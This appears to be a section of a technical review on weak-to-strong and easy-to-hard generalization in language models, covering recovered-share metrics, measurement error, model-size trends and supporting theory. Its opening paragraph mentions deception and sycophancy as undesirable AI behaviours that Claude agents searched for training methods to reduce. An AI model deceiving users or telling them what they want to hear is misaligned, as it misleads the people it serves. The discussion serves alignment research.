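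In August 2026, Anthropic reported better results on a different task. Claude agents searched for training methods that reduce ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used in the search. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of that model's alignment training. Its best method closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released model.

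Sonnet 5 is weaker than the Opus checkpoint it was improving, but it acted as a researcher, not a labeler. Benchmarks supplied the scores, and the roughly 2,000 training examples came from simple templates and public datasets, so the experiment does not measure how well a student learns from a weak supervisor's labels. Sonnet 5 also developed its method directly on the Opus checkpoint, so it is unknown whether a method tuned on a small model would have worked there.

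## Why the scale trends differ between studies

As model size increased, the recovered share rose in some experiments, fell in others and stayed flat in others, but the experiments also differed in nearly everything else that could affect the result. In the table, the starting score is the score the formula subtracts from the others. It is the untrained model's score (the floor) for SGR and the weak supervisor's score for PGR.

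| Study | Model sizes | Task | Measure of difficulty | Starting score | Ceiling | Recovered share as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | 7B to 70B | College exam questions | School level | Zero-shot | Ten college questions in the prompt | Flat |
| *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* | 7B and 34B | Competition mathematics | Competition level | None published | Fine-tuning on all levels | Falls with one set of solutions, flat with the other |
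| *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* | 1B to 14B | Six question sets | How often other models fail | Zero-shot | None | Unknown, but the same pattern of gains and losses at every size |
| Parashar and colleagues | 1.5B and 3B | MATH level 5 | Competition level | Zero-shot | Reinforcement learning on level 5 | Meaningless at 1.5B, 1 at 3B |
| Yu and colleagues | 1.5B and 7B | Five mathematics tests | Ratings from 1 to 10 | Untrained | Correct labels for all problems | Flat |
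| Pikus and colleagues | 4B and 14B | Grade-school word problems | The model's own failures | Untrained | Training on the hardest tenth | Rises |
| Yuan and colleagues | 14B and 32B | Mathematics and science | Not varied | Weak supervisor | Reinforcement learning with correct answers | Flat under a 1.5B supervisor |
| Burns and colleagues, weak labels | Seven orders of magnitude of compute | Language, chess, chat replies | Not varied | Weak supervisor | Fine-tuning on true labels | Rises on language, falls on chess, stays low on chat replies |
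| Burns and colleagues, easy data | Several sizes | Chess puzzles rated 2000 or above | Puzzle rating | Zero-shot | None published | Near 0, with no trend described |

Only Hase and colleagues and Parashar and colleagues measured all three scores that SGR needs, on hard problems, at more than one model size. Every other study is missing a score, uses a substitute for one, or starts from a different baseline. Some of the disagreement between studies therefore comes from how SGR was calculated, and that part is the easiest to remove.

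### The same share can give a different gap

The SGR formula implies that the absolute gap equals (1 − SGR) × (ceiling − floor). If SGR stays at 0.8 while the difference between ceiling and floor shrinks from 20 points to 5 as models grow, the gap falls from 4 points to 1. Someone who tracked only the gap would conclude that easy training works better in larger models, although the recovered share never changed. If the gap stays at 2 points instead, the same shrinkage lowers SGR from 0.9 to 0.6, which looks like a failure of easy training.

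For two model sizes, dividing one equation by the other gives

gap ratio = ratio of unrecovered shares × ratio of rooms

The gap is the room a model has to improve multiplied by the share of that room that training on easy problems leaves unrecovered. In the EasyRL study by Yu and colleagues, the gap after training on easy labels grew by a factor of 1.63 from 1.5B to 7B. The room grew by a factor of 1.59, from 6.9 points to 11.0, and the unrecovered share by only 1.02. The gap therefore widened almost entirely because the larger model had more to gain from training of any kind. In the word-problem study by Pikus and colleagues, the gap barely moved between the two Qwen3 models because the room grew by 15% while the unrecovered share shrank by 12%.

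In PGR, the room for improvement runs from the supervisor's score to the student's ceiling. If the supervisor stays the same while the student grows, the ceiling rises and the room widens. The room in SGR can shrink at the same time, because larger models often score higher before training.

| Student | Untrained | Trained on weak labels | Ceiling | Absolute gap | SGR formula | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
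| Smaller | 62 | 66 | 70 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Larger | 75 | 80 | 85 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The gap widens, SGR stays the same, and PGR rises. Three papers could therefore use these two students to report that scale hurts, makes no difference or helps, without any calculation error. This kind of effect is probably part of why PGR rose on the language tasks.

### What one point of error does to the ratio

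Llama-2-70B scored 48.3% on the whole MMLU-STEM-5 set without training and 56.8% with ten examples of mixed difficulty in the prompt. The supervision gap recovered (SGR) is the share of this 8.5-point difference that training on easy examples recovers, so a one-point error in the easy-trained score would change SGR by about 12 percentage points. On the college questions alone, where the upper score comes from hard examples, the difference is 5.3 points and the same error would change SGR by about 19 percentage points.

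The floor and ceiling contain errors too. If all three scores have independent errors of typical size σ, then

standard error of SGR ≈ σ × √(1 + SGR² + (1 − SGR)²) / room

At an SGR of 0.8, an error in the ceiling matters almost as much as one in the easy-trained score, and an error in the floor matters much less. If σ is one point, the standard error of SGR is 0.06 when the floor and ceiling are 20 points apart, 0.15 at 8.5 points and 0.26 at 5 points. A trend compares the SGRs of two model sizes, which makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. With 8.5 points between floor and ceiling at both sizes, SGR would have to change by more than 0.4 for the difference to exceed two standard errors. Testing every model on the same questions cancels some of this error, so the formula somewhat overstates it.

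Including easier questions in the test steadies the ratio but also changes what it measures. Hase and colleagues calculated SGR both ways for Llama-2-70B.

| Questions | SGR on hard questions | SGR on questions of all difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-STEM-5 | 0.97 ± 0.59 | 1.00 ± 0.27 |
| StrategyQA | 0.72 ± 0.93 | 0.87 ± 0.32 |
| GSM8k | 0.79 ± 0.60 | 0.98 ± 0.39 |

The intervals shrink by a third or more, and every estimate rises. The mixed test includes questions like those in the easy training set, so improvement on those questions raises the score for easy training. Several of the comparisons by size, including the main one for Llemma, used mixed tests, which may make easy training look better than a test of hard problems would.

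A systematic error in the floor would be harder to notice than noise. Hase and colleagues give the same untrained score, 48.3%, for the college questions as for the whole set. With examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70B did 4.5 points better on high school questions than on college ones, so its untrained score would probably be lower on the college questions than on the whole set. The two scores may match by chance. But if the college floor were 45%, the SGR for third-grade examples would be 0.73 instead of 0.57, and much of the decline with distance would disappear, while the SGR for high school examples would stay near 1.

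The way a model gives its answers can also reverse a trend. The widening gap for Llemma trained on MetaMath solutions was measured with greedy decoding, using one solution per problem. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* also reports scores for majority voting over 16 or 256 solutions, and for untrained models with either easy or level 5 examples in the prompt. The table gives the score with hard examples or full training minus the score with easy examples or easy training, in percentage points.

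| Use of MetaMath solutions | Solutions per problem | Gap at 7B | Gap at 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Examples in the prompt | 16 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Examples in the prompt | 256 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 16 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 256 | −0.8 | 2.2 |

From 7B to 34B, the gap widens in three rows, narrows in two and stays the same in one. All six rows come from the same 500 problems, so anyone could report the trend they expected by picking a single row.

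### Larger models start from a higher floor

Researchers usually sort the problems once and use the same easy and hard sets for every model, but the same problem isn't equally hard for every model. The Rasch formula gives the chance of a correct answer from a model's ability and a question's difficulty. If an easy question has difficulty −1 and a hard one has difficulty 2, a small model of ability 0 answers them correctly 73% and 12% of the time, while a large model of ability 3 answers them correctly 98% and 73% of the time. The hard question is as hard for the large model as the easy one is for the small model, so for the large model, "easy-to-hard" means going from questions it almost never misses to questions it usually gets right.

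The higher floor probably comes from pretraining, which should also raise the easy-trained score. On many language tasks, the largest models that Burns and colleagues tested needed little more than five examples as a cue. Easy examples should be nearly as good a cue as hard ones, so the absolute gap should be small in large models.

The labels on the examples in the prompt still had some effect, since accuracy was lower with a weak model's labels than with correct ones.

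The floor also depends on how well researchers prompt the model. On the hard GSM8k problems, Llama-2-70B scored 23.7% when trained on easy examples and 28.2% when trained on hard ones. The published SGR of 0.79 implies a floor of about 7%. If a better prompt had raised the floor to 20%, the same two scores would give an SGR of 0.45, and a floor of 23.7% would give an SGR of 0.

Zero-shot prompts tend to work better on larger models, which raises the floor used to calculate SGR. This could make SGR fall with size even if easy training works equally well at every size. When easy training scores slightly below hard training, a higher floor lowers SGR without changing the absolute gap. SGR stays at 1 regardless of the floor if the two scores are equal, as they nearly are on the college questions. Instruction tuning can also raise the floor, so Kordi and colleagues, who used instruction-tuned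 models, would probably have found less room for easy training to improve scores than Hase and colleagues, even with identical questions.

### The ceiling can be too low in small models

Reinforcement learning on hard problems can fail in a small model. This is why the SGR formula gave −3.9 for Qwen2.5 1.5B on level 5 of MATH, compared with 1.00 for the 3B model. Easy training already worked well at 1.5B, but plotting these two values against size makes easy-to-hard generalization appear to improve greatly.

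The absolute gap can mislead in the other direction. Between the same two models, the gap rose from −22 points to 0 because the larger model could learn from hard problems. If even larger models keep getting better at this, the gap could become positive and keep growing without easy training getting any worse.

A better ceiling would be the highest score that a model reaches after training on any selection of correctly labeled problems. By this definition, SGR is 1 for both Qwen2.5 models, because easy training matched the best of the three training sets that Parashar and colleagues compared. This definition would also have settled an ambiguity in the Llemma results. On levels 4 and 5, the 7B model trained on easy PRM800K solutions scored 0.8 points below the model trained on hard ones and 2.3 points above the model trained on everything, so the sign of the gap depends on which of those two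 models sets the ceiling.

The highest score from several noisy runs overestimates the ceiling on average. To avoid this, researchers would need to use a validation set to pick the training set, then measure the ceiling on separate test problems.

The ceiling in the Llama-2 comparison may be too low for a different reason, because it came from prompting with only ten college questions. The flat SGR near 1 reflects only the part of the gain that prompting can produce.

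### Distance may matter more than size

The difference in difficulty between training and test problems affects the results more visibly than model size does. Across a tenfold range of Llama-2 sizes, the gap stayed within 0.4 points of zero, while switching to third-grade examples widened it to 2.3 points at 70B alone. The gains from training also disappeared on problems far from the training level in the ten-level grids and the chess experiments.

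These results could all be consistent with a real effect of size that the experiments were badly placed to detect. Suppose the recovered share falls with distance as

SGR = e^(−distance / reach)

and that a larger model has twice the reach of a smaller one. The numbers below are invented to show the shape.

| Distance from training to test | Smaller model (reach 1) | Larger model (reach 2) | Difference |
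|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Under this formula, model size has a large effect at the middle distance and almost none at the short and long distances. With errors of 0.2 or more in each SGR, a researcher would see a flat trend near 1 at the short distance and a flat trend near 0 at the long one. The Llama-2 comparison resembles the top row, and the hard chess puzzles resemble the bottom row. The evidence doesn't show that reach grows with size, and real curves can fall below zero, which the formula doesn't allow. Still, flat trends at the short and long distances don't show that the trend is flat in the middle. The ten-level grids include middle distances, but they have no ceilings or repeated runs.

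The effect of distance between training and test data also depends on the training method. Burns and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning helped on data like the training data but often did poorly elsewhere, sometimes worse than zero-shot prompting. One suspected cause is that updating all the weights distorts useful features from pretraining. In their weak-to-strong experiments, they tried remedies such as fitting a linear probe before updating the other layers, limiting the size of the updates, and stronger regularization. None beat plain fine-tuning, but they didn't tune these methods carefully, and they weren't training on easy data.

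The amount of training also differed widely between studies. Hase and colleagues made about 12 weight updates in a typical QLoRA run, while Kordi and colleagues made about 75 even on ARC, one of their smaller datasets. Distant losses are more likely with the second study's longer training, whatever the model size.

### What theory predicts about larger students

Several mathematical results explain how a student can beat its supervisor, and some of them bear on the student's size. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat a task where each answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. They call the remaining difference between the student and its supervisor's labels the misfit, and they prove that

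student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

A student improves more on its supervisor when it matches the supervisor less closely. To see why, suppose the functions that the student can represent form a line, with the correct function somewhere on it. The supervisor is at a point 3 units along the line from the correct function and 4 units away from the line, so its squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. Training moves the student to the point on the line nearest the supervisor. The misfit, which is the squared distance between student and supervisor, is then 4² = 16, and the student's squared error is 3² = 9. The student has copied only the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent.

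In the paper's experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit. The paper also suggests choosing among several weak supervisors by training a student on each one's labels and keeping the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest.

The theorem alone doesn't predict a trend with size, because it doesn't determine how the misfit changes as students grow. If a student is flexible enough to reproduce every label, its misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees no gain. On language tasks, however, Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors. The theorem also requires the student's possible functions to form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This condition holds when training adjusts only the last linear layer, but usually fails when it adjusts a whole network.

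Xu and colleagues removed that requirement and the requirement that the student can represent the correct function exactly. They consider all the supervisors that could have produced a given student, since supervisors differ with the random draw of their training data. If the student's predictions equal the average of those supervisors' predictions, the student beats its supervisor on average by at least the expected misfit. In an example with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights, a sufficiently large student approaches this average while the misfit stays above zero.

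Averaging supervisors removes the mistakes that vary between them and keeps the ones they share. Suppose every supervisor is off by 0.2 in the same direction, and each also has a random error of typical size 0.3. One supervisor's average squared error is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Averaging many supervisors reduces it to about 0.04, and this gain of 0.09 equals the misfit between the average and a single supervisor. Larger students could therefore improve until the supervisors' shared mistakes limit them. For human supervisors, the shared mistakes may matter most.

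Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, ask whether a student's error can fall at a faster rate than its supervisor's as the data grow. In a scaling law of this kind, the error is proportional to *n* raised to a negative power, where *n* is the number of training examples. For example, if the exponent were −0.5 for the supervisor and −0.8 for the student, with the same constant in front, the student's error would be 16 times smaller than the supervisor's at 10,000 examples and 63 times smaller at a million.

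The models have a random, fixed first layer, so training changes only the output weights. Whether the student can reach a better exponent depends on how well its supervisor was tuned.

- If the supervisor has the best possible tuning, no student can improve on its exponent.
- If the supervisor's tuning is not optimal and its error comes mainly from sensitivity to its particular training sample, a student with the right size and penalty can always improve on it.
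- If its error comes mainly from being too simple or too heavily penalized, the student can improve on it in some settings.

In some cases the student reaches the best rate any method could achieve, even though the supervisor's error doesn't fall to zero however much data it gets. In an earlier result for linear regression without a regularization penalty, the exponent did not improve, so a larger student is not enough and regularization seems to be necessary.

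Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, put a limit on the gain in similar networks. They scale errors so that a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. The supervisor's only weakness is its limited number of neurons, and the student has infinitely many. Their formulas give

student's error ≥ (supervisor's error)²

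A student trained by a supervisor with an error of 0.1 can reach an error of 0.01 at best. It achieves this order of improvement on certain simple targets if training stops at the right time. Early in training, it has not yet learned enough of the target. Later, it copies more of the supervisor's mistakes, and with unlimited training it ends up no better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues also saw accuracy on the true labels rise and then fall during training. When a target mixes simple and complex parts, the ideal stopping times for the parts can conflict, which makes the improvement smaller. The results for networks with the common ReLU activation rest on an unproven assumption that simulations support.

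The inequality also limits PGR, at least when the ceiling has no error. The student can then remove at most a fraction 1 − *E* of the supervisor's error *E*, which is half when the error is 0.5 and 90% when it is 0.1. Better supervisors allow a higher PGR. Burns and colleagues also found higher PGR with better supervisors on language tasks and chess, but the comparison is loose because they scored accuracy, not squared error.

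### Why the theorems don't cover easy training data

All four papers assume that the problems with weak labels come from the same distribution as the test problems. Easy-to-hard training breaks this assumption by design. It also removes the supervisor's mistakes, which are the source of the gain in these theorems. If the easy data has correct labels, the supervisor's error on easy problems is zero, and so is the misfit of a student that learns them perfectly. The first inequality then gives an error of zero on easy problems and no information about hard ones.

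Suppose the correct answer to a problem is *x*₁ + *x*₂, and *x*₂ = 0 in every easy problem. A student model with a separate weight for each quantity can learn from easy problems that the weight on *x*₁ should be 1, but it learns nothing about the weight on *x*₂, which a penalty on large weights will set to 0. If *x*₂ has an average square of 1 on hard problems, the student's mean squared error there is 1. A student whose pretraining has already combined the two quantities into one feature, *x*₁ + *x*₂, has only one weight to learn. Easy problems fix that weight at 1, so the student's error on hard problems is 0.

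Both students are perfect on easy problems, so they differ on hard ones entirely because of the features they learned in pretraining. If larger models more often have features of the second kind, the recovered share rises with size. It doesn't rise if hard problems keep introducing quantities that pretraining has not tied to the easy ones. A theory of easy-to-hard training needs to describe how those features change with scale. The random-feature networks can't show this because they have no pretraining, and the theorem of Charikar and colleagues takes the student's features as given.

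The theory's other assumptions matter less, but they also differ from the experimental conditions. The most precise theoretical results concern squared error on numerical answers, while the experiments score multiple-choice answers, proofs, programs and chess moves. The proofs by Ran-Milo and colleagues about reinforcement learning do cover training on simpler problems than those in the test, but only for a one-layer model, and they don't cover the effect of adding parameters.

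### Models above 72 billion parameters

The opening table has no SGR for a model above 72 billion parameters. The largest open model in it is Qwen-72B, whose near-perfect SGR on StrategyQA probably reflects training on data from that set. The GPT-4 family includes larger models, and Burns and colleagues trained some models in that family on easy problems with correct labels, but they published too few scores to calculate an SGR.

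Repeating the Llama-2 comparison on a current frontier model would be simple, but the old question sets would measure the gap poorly. Some of them left little room for training to improve scores even for Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model. The table compares that model's untrained scores with its best scores after training on mixed difficulties.

| Question set | Test questions | Untrained | Best trained | Room | Change in SGR from a one-point error |
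|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,521 | 85.9 | 91.8 | 5.8 | 0.17 |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | 1,746 | 48.3 | 56.8 | 8.5 | 0.12 |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | 62.4 | 75.1 | 12.7 | 0.08 |
| GSM8k | 2,065 | 4.8 | 56.2 | 51.4 | 0.02 |

Any model that starts above Llama-2's trained score on ARC can gain at most 8.2 points from any training. Kordi and colleagues found almost no gains or losses on ARC with models of 14 billion parameters or fewer. On four of EleutherAI's 25 language datasets, even an 8B student had nothing left to recover. GSM8k leaves a lot of room for improvement mostly because Llama-2 responds poorly to a plain instruction, and most of that room would disappear for a model that writes out its reasoning without being shown examples.

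Larger test sets can make up for less room, but the number of questions needed grows quickly as the room shrinks. By the error formula above, measuring an SGR of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 questions if accuracy is near 50% and the room is 20 points. It takes about 4,400 with a floor of 90% and a ceiling of 95%, and about 12,000 with a floor of 96% and a ceiling of 98%. Using the same questions for every model lowers these numbers, while wrong answer keys raise them. Of the six sets that Kordi and colleagues divided into ten levels, only MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, has more than 1,000 per level.

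Harder tests are the obvious alternative. Kordi and colleagues give two examples of tests with only hard problems, the AIME mathematics contest and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. They warn that scores on such tests give little information about performance on easier problems. For SGR, the more immediate obstacle is finding easy training problems of the same kind, so that a change of subject isn't mistaken for a change in difficulty. An AIME contest also has only 15 problems, so each one is worth almost seven percentage points.

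Researchers could instead build a hard test from the questions that a frontier model gets wrong, which guarantees a low floor. But if the model solves some questions 30% of the time and the researchers keep the ones it failed once, it will solve about 30% of those on the next attempt without any training. Training on either easy or hard problems would then appear to add about 30 points, and SGR would come out close to 1. To avoid this, the researchers would have to choose questions that other models got wrong, or measure the floor again with fresh attempts.
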